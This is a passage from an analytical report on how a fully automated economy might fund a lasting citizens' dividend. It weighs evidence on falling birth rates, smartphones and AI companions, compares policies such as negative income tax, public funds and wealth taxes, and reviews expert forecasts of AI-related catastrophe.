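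The Gulf monarchies provide for their citizens more directly, largely through undemanding public jobs. Their national fertility rates are hard to interpret because they mix citizens with foreign residents, who make up nearly nine tenths of the population in Qatar and the United Arab Emirates and receive little of this support. Citizens have more children, and national statistics suggest fertility rates of roughly 2.5 to 3 for Saudi and Qatari citizens in recent years.

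Those rates are above replacement, but they have fallen a long way. Saudi Arabia's was about 7 births per woman in 1980. Oil wealth arrived alongside girls' schooling, cities and modern medicine, so the wealth itself may have had little to do with the decline. Religion, early marriage and, until recently, the small number of women in paid work may explain why births are still higher than in Finland. Finland's low birth rate and the higher rate among Saudi citizens show that secure provision alone neither ensures replacement-level births nor prevents them.

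### The Haredim and the Amish

Israel has the highest rate in the table. Its Haredi, or ultra-Orthodox, Jews average between six and seven children per woman, well above the national average. The Pew Research Center's 2016 survey of Israel found that 94% of Jews raised as Haredim still identified as Haredi. School and census records suggest that more of them leave, perhaps one in seven.

The Haredim are especially relevant to Marc because only about half of Haredi men have a job. Many of the others study religious texts full time and live on stipends, donations, state benefits and their wives' wages. They show that men can have large families without paid work. But Marc's dividend would not give him the respected role that these men get from study, or the matchmakers who help most of them marry in their early twenties.

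Money has some influence on birth rates even among Haredi Jews. Israel cut its child allowances sharply in 2003, and the Haredi fertility rate fell from about 7.5 to about 6.5 children per woman within a few years. That was still about three times the replacement rate, so the allowances were not the main reason for large families.

The Amish have similar numbers of children under almost opposite economic arrangements. They work hard on farms and in small businesses, and mostly refuse government benefits. Women average six or more children, and about 85% to 90% of those children join the church as adults. With six children per woman and 85% retention, each generation would be about 2.4 times as large as the last. This fits the population's growth from about 178,000 in 2000 to about 411,000 in 2025, a 2.3-fold increase.

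Both groups marry early and almost universally, live in close communities that expect children, and deliberately limit outside media. The Amish restrict telephones and computers, and many Haredi rabbis permit only phones that block most of the internet. But both groups had large families long before smartphones, so their high birth rates are weak evidence that technology lowers births elsewhere. Secular Israeli Jews, who use phones as much as anyone, still average about two children, far more than secular people in most rich countries.

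Strong religious communities do not always keep having large families. Utah, where most people have a Mormon background, long had one of the highest fertility rates in the United States, but its rate is now below replacement. Whether high-fertility groups eventually outnumber everyone else depends on how long they keep having more children than others, as the debate about selection showed.

### The iPhone and American births

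American births began to decline in 2007, the year Apple released the iPhone. Many economists first blamed the recession that started that December, but births kept falling through the long recovery. The fall was steepest among the young. Between 2007 and 2024, birth rates fell by 70% at ages 15 to 19 and 47% at ages 20 to 24, but rose by 14% at ages 35 to 39.

Two events can occur in the same year without one causing the other, so Myers and Hooper (2026), in *Is the iPhone Birth Control?*, looked for places where people could not use the new phone. Until February 2011, Apple sold it in the United States only for AT&T's network, whose mobile broadband covered all of South Dakota and none of Montana. Myers and Hooper compared 914 counties where AT&T reached more than 90% of residents with 1,399 where it reached fewer than 10%. Because pregnancy takes nine months, the phone could first have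 affected births in 2008.

Teenage births fell by 26.0% between 2007 and 2011 in the covered counties and by 13.8% in the uncovered ones. The covered counties were far more urban, so this difference is not an estimate of the iPhone's effect. Myers and Hooper corrected for this in two ways. They gave more weight to uncovered counties that resembled the covered ones in race, urban population and voting. They also used synthetic difference-in-differences, which gives more weight to uncovered counties whose births had followed a similar trend before 2008, then measures how far the trends diverged afterwards.

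| Age | Fall in births, matching on county characteristics | Fall in births, matching on earlier births |
|---|---|---|
| 15–19 | 4.5% | 8.0% |
| 20–24 | 3.2% | 6.6% |
| 25–29 | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| 30–34 | 2.7% | 3.6% |

Myers and Hooper scaled these results up to the whole country by assuming that the effect in each county was proportional to AT&T's coverage. The general fertility rate, or births per 1,000 women aged 15 to 44, fell by 6.2 between 2007 and 2011. They attribute 2.1 to 3.2 of that decline to the iPhone, which gives their headline figure of 33% to 52%.

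The percentage applies only to those four years. By 2024 the general fertility rate had fallen by about 15 births per 1,000 women, so the same 2.1 to 3.2 births are 14% to 21% of the total decline. Smartphones may well have had a larger effect after 2011, when almost everybody acquired one, but by then no counties without them were left for comparison.

Myers and Hooper's most persuasive check uses two other carriers, Verizon and Sprint, which had broadband but no iPhone. They report no effect on births to women under 25 in these carriers' areas in 2008 and 2009. Births should have fallen there too if fast networks just happened to be in places where births were already falling. By 2011, after both carriers had begun selling Android smartphones, births to these women were 8% lower in Sprint's areas.

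The Oxford demographer Jennifer Dowd (2026), in *Did the iPhone Cause the Baby Bust?*, is unconvinced, mainly because AT&T built its network where customers were numerous and well off rather than at random. Typical household income was about $74,000 in the covered counties and $56,300 in the others. Similar counties without coverage were so hard to find that the first method relies on the equivalent of just 77. The housing crash also hit cities especially hard. Myers and Hooper control for unemployment, poverty, income and house prices, but urban couples may have reacted differently to the same losses.

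Dowd also reads the checks differently. Verizon's coverage was associated with significantly fewer births among women aged 25 to 39 before it sold iPhones or Android phones, and Dowd sees a significant effect for Sprint at ages 20 to 24, where Myers and Hooper report none. The results for older women matter to the headline figure because roughly three tenths of the missing births that Myers and Hooper attribute to the iPhone would have been to women over 30, at ages where the Verizon check failed. They estimate that births to women over 30 would have risen by about 4% without the iPhone, instead of by 0.7%.

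Another problem is that few people had an iPhone. According to the blog post *my take on that iphone fertility paper* (2026), fewer than 6% of American adults owned one by 2010. In May 2011, only about one in eight Americans aged 20 to 24 did. Myers and Hooper estimate that in 27% of randomly matched couples of that age in covered counties, at least one partner would have had an iPhone. To produce the estimated effect, births to those couples would have had to fall by 14% to 37%. They think this is possible because a phone also affects its owner's friends. For example, if a few people stop organising parties, couples who would have met at those parties don't meet.

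Such spillovers may be real, but they don't easily explain when the estimated effects appear or which women they appear among. The effect on teenagers appears as early as 2008, when the phone was expensive, slow and nearly useless for video. The estimated effect is also about as large for married women as for unmarried women, and for later births as for first births, whereas fewer parties should mainly affect single people. There is no effect among Black women, which Myers and Hooper find hard to explain.

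The study is therefore decent evidence that births fell faster in well-connected counties after 2007, but weaker evidence that the iPhone was the reason. Dowd suggests testing whether AT&T coverage also predicts things a phone should not affect, such as foreclosures. If it does, the recession is the more likely cause.

### Many shallow ties and few deep ones

Hudson and Moscoso Boedo offer a theory of how phones in general could reduce births. They think digital technology has made it almost effortless to keep up many shallow connections, while a close relationship takes as much time as ever. In their theory, people therefore spend less time building close relationships, and fewer form couples, stay together and have children.

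In their model, people divide their time between work, leisure and investing in close relationships. The depth of a person's relationships builds up with the time they invest and wears away at a rate δ each year:

depth this year = (1 − δ) × depth last year + time invested.

The chance of having a child in a given period is

1 − e^(−depth / κ),

where κ determines how much depth it takes. Suppose that δ is 10%, κ is 1 and someone devotes a fifth of their time to close relationships. Depth settles at 2 and the chance is 86%. If the time halves, the chance falls to 63%, and if it halves again, to 39%. The first loss does the least damage, so a society could spend a long time drifting apart before births dropped sharply.

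In a model that Hudson and Moscoso Boedo fit to American data, people spend less time on relationships as phones get cheaper and more of their friends use them, because both changes make leisure more enjoyable. When they hold the relative price of phones at its 2007 level, the fall in births is 43% smaller.

Some trends fit this explanation. Between 2003 and 2024, the time Americans aged 15 to 24 spent socialising in person fell from 53 to 35 minutes a day, while their time on games and computer leisure rose from 36 to 67 minutes. The share of adults aged 25 to 44 who were married fell from 64% to 54%. Hudson and Moscoso Boedo calculate that this decline in marriage accounts for about 70% of the fall in children per adult, and that smaller families among married people account for the rest.

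In Finland, by contrast, cited research attributes about three quarters of the fall in first births since 2010 to couples who already lived together. A shortage of couples therefore can't be the main problem there, though weaker relationships might be. South Korea's fertility rate had already fallen below 1.1 in 2005, before smartphones, so phones can't be the only cause of very low fertility.

The 43% figure also relies on the model's assumption that births depend on depth alone. The model leaves out housing, contraception and women's wages, so some of the changes it attributes to phones may be due to those factors. A rival model of Japan, in which single people enjoy digital leisure more than couples do, explains 73% of the fall in births there. Since different mechanisms can each explain so much, a good fit is not strong evidence for either.

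Hudson and Moscoso Boedo have separate evidence from terrain. Mobile networks are expensive to build in mountains, and teenage births fell less in counties where rugged ground had delayed the networks. This evidence is more convincing than a fitted curve, although mountainous counties differ from flat ones in other ways that could affect births.

If the theory is right, it is bad news for Marc's country, because a dividend would not make close relationships quicker to build, and better machines would keep making solitary leisure more attractive. But Marc also has all the hours that Rosa spent at work. The model keeps working time fixed, so it doesn't show how he would divide them.

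### AI companions

Phones take up time that people could spend with a partner, but an AI companion could become an alternative to having one. These companions are already fairly common. *Simulated Soulmates*, an Institute for Family Studies report by Brian Willoughby and colleagues, describes a survey of more than 2,000 Americans aged 18 to 30 who were seriously dating, engaged or married. About 15% regularly used a chatbot that simulates a committed romantic partner. Half of these users wished their human partner behaved more like the AI, and more than half had not fully told their partner about their use of it.

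Regular users were 46% less likely to be in a stable relationship and 40% less likely to communicate well with their partner, yet they reported being more satisfied with the relationship. Willoughby and colleagues suggest that companions soothe people while quietly undermining their commitment. It is equally possible that people in shaky relationships turn to companions for comfort, and one survey at one point in time can't distinguish between these explanations. Everyone in the sample already had a partner, so the results don't show whether companions keep single people single, which is probably the more important route to fewer births.

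*Digital Desire*, by Grace, Li and Ajao-Rotimi, reviews 32 studies of intimate relationships with AI. Most participants were in their twenties and thirties. Some studies report that users become less motivated to find a human partner. Others report that AI companions comfort socially anxious people, which might make it easier for them to meet someone. Many users want to have children with their AI partner, and a few describe the partner as pregnant, so people can evidently still want a family when an AI takes the place of a human partner. Grace and colleagues think an effect on births is plausible but say that studies following people over time would have to confirm it.

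These correlations do not show that AI companions reduce births. A rough calculation suggests that present use could not explain much of the low birth rate. If 15% of young Americans used companions regularly and had a fifth fewer children as a result, births would fall by 3%, taking the American rate from 1.57 to about 1.52. The existing gap between 1.57 and replacement is about ten times that drop. Companions in Marc's lifetime could be far more capable and widely used, but surveys of today's chatbots can't measure the effect they would have.

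AI could also make parenthood easier. The Princeton demographer Alícia Adserà (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and fertility*, describes four ways AI may affect births over the next twenty years. AI could change the pay and job security of men and women, improve fertility treatment, alter how dating apps match people, and influence what social media users believe about when to have children and how much effort it takes. The essay is mainly about inequality between groups. For example, better fertility treatment may chiefly help couples who can afford it, and dating apps may pair graduates with each other even more often than now. Adserà leaves open whether total births would rise or fall.

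In a 2023 survey cited by Adserà, 65 AI experts in Britain and Japan estimated that machines could do 44% of housework within ten years but only 28% of caring. In the formula for leisure and children given earlier, cutting the time each child takes by 28% would raise a couple's preferred number of children by 39%, enough to lift a fertility rate of 1.5 to replacement. But this assumes that the same machines would leave the appeal of other leisure unchanged, which seems unlikely.

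### Careers, housework and trust

Claudia Goldin, the Harvard economic historian who won the 2023 Nobel prize in economics, emphasizes relations between men and women. In *Babies and the Macroeconomy*, she compares countries that grew rich gradually, such as Sweden, Denmark and the United States, with countries that grew rich quickly after the Second World War, including Japan, South Korea, Italy and Spain. In the second group, women gained education and careers within a generation, while many men still expected the kind of marriage their parents had. A woman who had a child risked doing nearly all the work at home and losing her career.

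The division of housework fits this account. Women in Japan and Italy do about three hours more unpaid work a day than men, while women in Sweden do less than one hour more. In a later paper, *The Downside of Fertility*, Goldin argues that as women gain independence, births depend increasingly on whether men can convince women they will be reliable fathers.

This is a good explanation of why births in South Korea and Italy fell so far below those in Scandinavia around the turn of the century. It is less helpful for the period since 2010, when births fell fast in Finland, even though fathers there take on far more of the work than fathers in Japan and attitudes did not suddenly become more traditional.

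Full automation would remove part of the conflict Goldin describes. In Marc's country, a mother has no career to lose, and an individual dividend would leave her with her own income if the father left. Couples could still disagree over who gets up at night, and machines seem likely to take over childcare later than cleaning. If Goldin is right, births might recover somewhat once careers no longer mattered, especially in countries where women now give up the most. None of the other explanations in this section gives as clear a reason to expect a rise.

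### A decline that costs little

The evidence that low births make everyone poorer by shrinking the workforce is weaker than governments' alarm often suggests. Daron Acemoglu and colleagues found in a 2026 study that lower birth rates had raised output per person by encouraging labour-saving technology. When workers are scarce, firms gain more from machines that replace them. The finding agrees with Acemoglu and Restrepo's earlier paper *Demographics and Automation* (2022), which showed that countries whose workforces were ageing faster, such as Germany, Japan and South Korea, had installed more industrial robots.

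Fewer births also raise output per person temporarily, even without any change in technology, because workers become a larger share of the population. Suppose that people live to 80 and work from 20 to 60, so half of a steady population works. If births fall by a third, then twenty years later there are fewer children but just as many workers. Workers make up 55% of the population, and output per person is 9% higher. This gain disappears as the smaller generations grow up, so the effects of births staying low matter more for Marc's country.

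David Weil, an economist at Brown University, estimates that low fertility reduces living standards only slightly in the long run. The same imaginary population helps to explain why. At 1.4 children per woman, workers eventually make up 48% of the population instead of 50%, because the share of pensioners rises by more than the share of children falls. Output per person is therefore about 4% lower. But the workforce shrinks by about 1.3% a year, so the country needs fewer new offices, roads and machines. If its capital is worth three years of output, the investment it needs each year falls by about 4% of output, which roughly cancels the loss.

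The balance is worse if births fall further. At one child per woman, output per person is 11% lower, while the saving on investment is only about 7%. Pensioners also tend to cost more than children, mainly because of health care. In some countries the cost is higher than this calculation suggests, and the years of adjustment can be difficult where promised pensions are too generous.

The most serious economic objection comes from *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022) by the Stanford economist Charles Jones. It showed that if new ideas come from people, a shrinking population eventually stops producing enough of them, and living standards stagnate. But AI systems already do a growing share of research. Where they can do all of it, as in Marc's country, a shrinking population need not reduce the supply of new ideas.

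Today's governments at least have a financial reason to want more births, because most children grow up to pay taxes. South Korea has spent roughly $270 billion since 2006 trying to raise its birth rate, as Myers and Hooper note, and the rate still fell by about a third. Marc's country would have a financial reason to want fewer births, because a child who lived to 85 would draw $3.4 million in dividends and pay in nothing.

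Employers, pension funds and treasuries would largely stop pressing governments about falling births, but people would still have other reasons to worry. Would-be grandparents might be disappointed, villages would empty, and some citizens would mind that their language or nation was disappearing. It is unclear whether these concerns could lead a government to act, particularly as each generation would grow up with fewer children around and might regard that as normal.

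## How proposed arrangements are scored, simulated and forecast

To keep its dividend, Marc's country would have to decide how to pay it, how to fund it and how to protect it from later governments. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) surveys the options economists have proposed. Some pay people through a basic income, a gift of capital to everyone (universal basic capital), or state-issued permits for computing power and robots. Others raise money, for example by taxing capital, wealth, land, energy, consumption, robots, computing power or tokens (the small chunks of text by which AI companies measure use).

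Growiec and colleagues follow inequality through three stages, in which AI is first a tool that people use, then does some essential tasks alone, and finally does all of them. In the last stage, software can spread to any available machine at almost no cost, so computers and robots become the scarce input and their owners receive nearly all income. They conclude that policies that share out this income are the most likely to reduce inequality permanently. They favour universal basic capital, or a basic income that is funded by capital taxes and rises with capital income.

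A simplified version of their formula shows why. Suppose wages have a standard deviation of 0.6 times their average, capital income has a standard deviation of 3 times its average, and the two are uncorrelated. When capital income makes up 30% of all income, the standard deviation of total income is about equal to the average. When it makes up all income, the standard deviation is three times the average. A 50% tax on capital income, with the revenue shared equally, would then halve the standard deviation, while a wage tax would have no effect because there would be no wages to tax.

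The framework also treats income that goes to foreign investors the same as income that goes to AI systems acting for themselves, because a country's residents receive neither.

### Who pays and who can cancel

Inequality is only part of Marc's problem, because an equal payment can still stop.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who can cancel it | What recipients could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic income | Taxpayers, in the end mostly machine owners | Parliament, or a government that lets inflation erode it | Vote, protest, live on savings |
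| Negative income tax | Taxpayers, in the end mostly machine owners | Parliament, or officials who tighten the income test | Vote, protest, live on savings |
| Public fund | The firms it owns | Whoever controls the fund or its payout rule | Vote, or sue if the law gives them a claim |
| Universal basic capital | The firms people hold shares in | A government that seizes shares, or courts that stop protecting them | Sell or move any shares they still hold |
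| Computing allowance or permits | Firms that need the computing power or permits | Data-centre operators, or the state that issues permits | Use any machines they physically hold |
| Land and resource taxes | Owners of land and minerals | Parliament | Vote, or live off any land they own |
| Legal entrenchment | Nobody, since it only protects another arrangement | A supermajority, or officials who ignore the courts | Sue, or appeal to voters |

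Under a negative income tax that guaranteed $40,000 and withdrew 50 cents for every dollar of other income, Rosa would receive $40,000 if she had no other income, $10,000 if she earned $60,000, and nothing if she earned $80,000 or more. A basic income of $40,000 with a 50% tax on earnings would leave her with the same amount, at least on earnings up to $80,000. The main difference is that less money passes through the treasury under a negative income tax, but the two are identical once nobody earns anything.

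Epoch AI ranks several of these arrangements by how much control recipients have over the capital that pays them. Recipients of a basic income control that capital only by voting for the officials who tax and regulate firms. A public fund adds a shareholder's vote, and it collects dividends wherever a firm moves. Universal basic capital gives each person the shareholder's vote and the dividends directly.

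But people who own shares can sell them. In 1992 Russia began giving almost every citizen a privatisation voucher, and many people sold theirs for a few dollars. Within a few years a small group of businessmen controlled much of the country's industry. A government could restrict sales, as Epoch AI suggests, but a single gift of shares would still not provide for people born later. If Rosa and Ines had sold their shares and spent the money, Marc would inherit none. The state would then have to give shares to every newborn, which would bring back the problem of dilution.

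A computing allowance would give each person time on AI systems to use or sell. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested something like this in 2024. The allowance would have to be a share of total capacity, because a fixed amount of computing loses value as prices fall. Under a permit scheme, firms would have to rent a permit from residents for each robot or unit of computing power. Both the allowance and the permits would depend on someone else's cooperation, since whoever runs a data centre can lock people out of it.

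Land and resource taxes are hard to avoid, but a parliament can repeal them like any other tax. Legal entrenchment makes repeal harder. Germany's constitution, for example, forbids any amendment that would remove its protection of human dignity. Such a guarantee works only while officials obey the courts, and in a fully automated state the officials might be software that a few people control. Entrenchment would also make it difficult to correct a bad rule about who counts as a claimant.

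Epoch AI doubts that transfers to people who don't work are bound to end. Rich countries already support many elderly and disabled people whose labour has little market value. The rich pay their taxes partly because other taxpayers fund a legal system that punishes tax evaders, and owners of machines might hold one another to their obligations in the same way. Epoch AI concedes that the same reasoning would support relying on philanthropy alone, with owners shunning anyone who stopped giving, which nobody seems to propose.

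### How Google DeepMind compared the options

Google DeepMind has published two policy comparisons, both titled *Economic Policy for AGI*. The research paper covers 24 measures in labour markets, welfare and taxation. Jacobs and Imas (2026), two of the company's economists, evaluate eleven policies in the essay, which is for a wider audience. The DeepMind Institute, which published the essay, describes its essays as conversation starters and not as Google's official view.

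The paper considers disruptions ranging from a mild shock, in which people need some time to find new jobs, to a "post-labour asymptote", a theoretical limit at which the economy no longer needs human work. Several AI agents then automatically assess the 24 measures across this range. Based on these assessments, the paper recommends a phased "least regret" strategy centred on a negative income tax and supported by targeted industrial policy.

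Jacobs and Imas group their criteria under four headings: welfare and resilience, agency and democratic empowerment, feasibility and implementation, and durability across scenarios. A generous payment from an unaccountable government could do well on welfare and badly on agency. A payment could be durable across scenarios, because it suits every level of automation, yet might not last for generations if it depends on a vote each year. Feasibility can even make a payment less permanent, since a parliament can often repeal an easily introduced payment with little difficulty.

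In decision theory, a policy's regret is the difference between its result and the best result any policy would have achieved in the same circumstances. A cautious planner picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest. The scores below are invented, and 10 is the best score.

| Policy | Mild disruption | Severe disruption | No need for human work | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 9 | 4 | 1 | 9 |
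| Negative income tax | 7 | 8 | 7 | 3 |
| Universal basic capital | 4 | 7 | 10 | 5 |

The negative income tax ranks first because it doesn't do badly in any scenario. But only the "no need for human work" column matters for Marc, and universal basic capital does better in that column. A least-regret strategy suits a government that doesn't know how far automation will go. Someone asking whether an arrangement would survive full automation is already assuming that full automation happens, and might reasonably choose differently.

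The case for a negative income tax is strongest during the transition. If Rosa's earnings fell from $60,000 to $20,000, her payment would rise from $10,000 to $30,000 without a new law, and it would fall again if she found better work. The government wouldn't need to know in advance whose job would disappear. But payments would be highest just when taxes on wages raised the least, so the scheme would need revenue from capital or natural resources. Officials would also have to check everyone's income, which would give them more ways to reduce a payment than an equal dividend would.

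### What scores from AI agents are worth

Scoring 24 policies in, for example, five scenarios on four criteria takes 480 judgements. Human experts would find this tedious and might apply different standards on different days. AI agents can make the judgements quickly and repeat them with changed instructions. If a policy stays near the top when researchers change the wording, the weights or the underlying model, its high rank at least doesn't depend on those choices.

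Agreement among agents is much weaker evidence that the ranking is right when their errors are correlated. Suppose each agent's score is typically off by one point. If the errors were independent, the average of a hundred scores would typically be off by only about 0.1. If the errors had a correlation of 0.8 because the agents had learned from the same texts, the average would be off by about 0.9, which is little better than one agent's score.

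Researchers also can't easily test the scores against history. They could describe Alaska in 1982 and ask the agents whether the dividend would keep its value, but the language model's training data probably includes what happened next. No text describes how a fully automated country treated its people, so the agents can only combine what people have already written about that question. Their scores are most useful as an organised summary of existing arguments. Outsiders have good reason to repeat such a comparison with other models, because a company that profits from automation has an interest in the result.

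How policies rank also depends on the criterion used. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) compares policies by whether they stop firms from automating too much. Suppose one of ten similar firms saves $10,000 by replacing a worker with a machine. The worker then spends less, which costs each of the ten firms $2,000 in profits. The firm that dismissed the worker still gains $8,000, but the ten firms together lose $10,000.

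By this measure, a basic income achieves nothing. People receive it whether or not they have a job, so they still spend less after losing one, and firms have the same reason to automate. A tax on capital income doesn't help either, because it reduces what a firm saves by automating and what it loses in sales by the same proportion. Retraining and giving workers shares in firms correct part of the problem. Only a tax on automation corrects all of it. In this example the tax is $18,000, which equals the harm to the other nine firms.

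That ranking doesn't contradict Google DeepMind's, because a payment can protect people from hardship without changing how much firms automate. Calling one policy "best" therefore means little without specifying what it is best for.

Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, matches its policies to the level of unemployment. At 10% unemployment, its *Policy on the AI Exponential* prioritizes better unemployment insurance, with extra help for particular industries and for basic needs. For unprecedented levels of unemployment, it considers basic income, public funds and shared equity, though Anthropic is less certain of the right answers there. In a related plan for the United States, Anthropic explains that each tier of policies allows time to judge whether the next is necessary.

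Waiting is sensible if the worst may never happen, but people who wait can lose their bargaining power. Rosa's generation would have had little left by the time it reached the highest tier. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* raises a similar objection to offers from AI companies, arguing that people usually have to extract a social contract from the powerful. Bismarck's pensions are a partial counterexample, since the government introduced them itself, although under pressure from a strong socialist movement.

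### A simulated economy

*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) simulates an economy with many households, a business sector, a government and the rest of the world. Robots work alongside routine workers and AI systems alongside office workers, and machines gradually take over more tasks. Households receive wages, dividends and a basic income, and they spend a much larger share of their income from work than of their income from capital. Every payment by one party is a receipt for another, so money can't appear from nowhere.

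Some households are persistently better investors than others. The standard deviation of returns is about five percentage points, and 92% of a household's advantage carries over to the next year. A household that earns five points more than average can therefore expect to earn about two and a half points more eight years later. This concentrates wealth even though no household starts with a special privilege. Without redistribution, the wealth Gini coefficient settles at about 0.63, and the richest 1% own about 24% of all wealth.

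Wossnig then tries different taxes. An annual wealth tax lowers the Gini to about 0.15, whereas an income tax that pays for a basic income leaves it close to 0.63. This is partly because a wealth tax can take more than a fortune earns. If $10 million earns 5% a year, a 40% income tax takes $200,000 of the $500,000 earned, so the fortune grows by $300,000 before spending. A 6% wealth tax takes $600,000, so the fortune shrinks by $100,000. An income tax below 100% can't shrink it unless the owner spends more than the income left after tax.

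In the simulation, the government stays solvent under any form of ownership as long as taxes are high enough, and it can use surpluses to build a public fund. If a government promises a basic income on too narrow a tax base, its debt grows without limit. With 5% interest, 3% growth and a yearly deficit of 2% of output before interest, debt that starts at 60% of output reaches about 190% after thirty years and more than 400% after sixty.

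The most distinctive result is that, in the simulation, foreigners eventually own about 70% of the capital in a country that imports its AI. British firms that use American models pay licence fees, which Wossnig sets at a total of roughly an eighth of British output. In Rosa's country, where output is $500 billion, such fees would send $6,250 per resident abroad each year. The foreign owners save much of this income by buying shares in the importing country's firms. If the fees grow as automation spreads, foreigners end up owning almost all of the country's capital.

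A country can reach this money by taxing the revenue that foreign AI companies earn there, or by taxing the fee as it crosses the border. A wealth tax on residents can't reach it because the owner lives elsewhere, and corporate, robot and token taxes largely miss it. A fund that owned only local factories could therefore receive good dividends at first while the most valuable income went abroad. For a country where the owners live, such as the United States, Wossnig instead finds that progressive taxes and wealth taxes are most effective.

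Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) are more hopeful about taxing AI use. In *Token Taxes*, they propose surcharges that sellers collect at the point of sale. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because a percentage surcharge in the buyer's country would work much like the revenue tax that succeeds in the simulation. A fixed charge per token would be harder to sustain because token prices are falling, by about 200-fold a year according to the critic Dave Friedman, whom Wossnig cites. At that rate, a charge that began at 10% of the price would be twenty times the price a year later.

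### Which assumptions matter

Wossnig tested how much the results depend on the inputs and found that differences in investment returns matter most for inequality. How rich people respond to a wealth tax matters less, though Wossnig cautions that the tests measure this effect imprecisely. The simulation assumes that for each percentage point of tax, households aim to hold 2% of their shares abroad. That figure comes from studies of real wealth taxes, and applying it to an economy where investors could rebuild their machines in another country within a few years is a guess.

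A wealth Gini of 0.15 is also far below anything in modern records. Norway and Switzerland tax wealth every year, mostly at rates of about 1% or less, and wealth in both countries remains very unequal. A much higher tax could have a much larger effect, but no country's data can confirm the predicted size of that effect.

Other results follow from the simulation's accounting assumptions. Production always runs at full capacity, so a shortage of customers, the source of all the harm in *The AI Layoff Trap*, can't occur. Shares always trade at the value of the machines behind them, which rules out bubbles and panics. The AI licence fee stays fixed in most runs, which Wossnig considers cautious because market power would probably raise it.

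For questions about generations, the simulation's most important assumption is that when a household dies, a new one with little wealth replaces it. Fortunes therefore break up regularly, and an investor's advantage fades to less than a tenth of its size within thirty years. Real families can leave their wealth to their children, and a machine that manages a family's investments might stay good at it forever. Both would make wealth more concentrated after several generations than it is in the simulation.

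### Experts' odds of failure

Some researchers state a probability without building a model. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Duvenaud estimated a 70 to 80% chance that much of what humanity values will be destroyed by 2100. Barnett gives odds that wages will fall below subsistence, which is a much milder outcome because people could still live well on transfers.

Other forecasts are far lower. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts and colleagues, found a median estimate of 5% for human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Other respondents were asked about the same outcome specifically because people could not control AI, and their median was 10%. The narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one, so answers to such questions evidently depend on the wording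 and on who is asked.

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for AI experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records on short-term questions. The median expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The two groups' estimates hardly converged after months of discussion.

Duvenaud's outcome is broader than extinction. If ten billion people lived comfortably but had no influence over the AI systems that governed them, that might count as losing much of what humanity values, even though humanity had survived. The numbers therefore differ partly because they are for different outcomes, though definitions probably don't explain the whole gap.

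Forecasters can check short-term predictions. The tournament's superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. One miss proves little, but a forecaster's record on hundreds of such questions can show whether events they give a 10% chance happen about a tenth of the time. Nobody has such a record for predicting what happens to civilisations after full automation.

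People would learn little about who is right as the years pass. If the risk were spread evenly from now to 2100, a 75% forecast would imply a 17% chance of failure in the first ten years, and a 5% forecast would imply less than 1%. A decade without disaster would therefore favour the lower forecast by only 1.2 to 1, and would be even weaker evidence against Duvenaud, who expects a long comfortable period before anything goes badly wrong.

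Even in 2100, a single outcome wouldn't settle which forecast was better. Survival would favour a 5% forecast of failure over a 75% one by about 4 to 1, while failure would favour the higher forecast by 15 to 1, though there might be nobody left to score it or no agreement on what counted as failure. A warning might also lead people to prevent what it predicts. Duvenaud's number is best understood as a measure of how seriously someone who has studied the mechanism takes it. The reasons behind it, such as people's declining usefulness to states and firms, are easier to test than the number.

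### Births and revolt over generations

None of these assessments simulates births or political revolt over several generations. Growiec and colleagues divide income among a given population and deliberately leave people's preferences unspecified. Wossnig keeps the number of households constant and the tax policy fixed within each run, and the simulation doesn't let a frustrated majority overthrow the government or a small group of owners capture it. Google DeepMind's scenarios differ in how far AI displaces labour, but not in how many children people have. Under its heading on democratic empowerment, the essay evaluates politics but doesn't model how it changes over time.

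Earlier models cover either births or politics. Yango's covers births, and the revolt models of Acemoglu and Robinson and of Ova cover politics. Combining the two could change the answer, because population and politics affect each other. In the earlier projection for Marc's country, the large-family group becomes the majority. It could then vote down any limit on new claims, even as the dividend fell. Other residents might foresee this and restrict the group's rights while those residents were still the majority.

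A shrinking population would raise the dividend per person, which might keep people content, but it could also make the payments easier to end. If machines ran the country and the number of voters fell from ten million to one million, fewer people would have to be bribed, misled or outvoted. However, the owners would gain less by ending the payments, because the payments would take a smaller part of output. A useful model would have to include both effects and some way to estimate how strong they are.

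### Scoring Rosa's fund

The table shows scores for Rosa's public fund as a worked example. A score of 10 means the fund would very probably pass the test for two centuries, and 0 means it would very probably fail. The ranges are judgements, and a wide range means the evidence rules out little.

| Test | Score | What rests on data | What rests on judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding | 6–9 | Large public funds exist and earn steady returns | Output under full automation, and how the fund would acquire the machines |
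| Protection from cancellation | 2–6 | Governments have cut dividends and changed payout rules | How people would defend a payment when nobody needed their work |
| Dilution, if only people can claim | 3–7 | Some groups keep large families for generations | Whether they would do so for centuries |
| Dilution, if digital minds can claim equally | 0–1 | None | How cheap copies would be, and whether the law could limit them |
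| Births | 2–8 | Cash has small effects, and secure countries have low birth rates | What people would do without careers or wages |

Funding scores well because the fund receives its income directly, not through a tax that mobile investors can avoid. But the fund would be hard to build. At the 3% withdrawal rate that guides Norway's fund, paying out $400 billion a year would require about $13 trillion of assets. If automated factories safely returned 20%, $2 trillion would be enough. One way to build the fund would be to require firms to give it new shares worth 2% of their existing shares every year. After 35 years, it would own half of every firm.

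Sweden tried a modest version of this. In 1976 the trade union economist Rudolf Meidner proposed that large firms hand over part of their profits as new shares in funds for workers. In 1984 the government created a much weaker scheme, which used taxes on profits and payrolls to buy shares. A centre-right government abolished it after winning the 1991 election. The funds never paid individual dividends, so voters had no regular payment to lose. Alaska's politicians have cut that state's dividend but never cancelled it. This suggests that a visible payment to everybody has some protection against being abolished, but not enough to keep its value.

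The fund is hard to protect over the long term because even a small annual risk of cancellation adds up. At a risk of 1% a year, it would have a 37% chance of lasting a century and a 13% chance of lasting two. A 90% chance of lasting two centuries would require an annual risk of no more than about 1 in 1,900.

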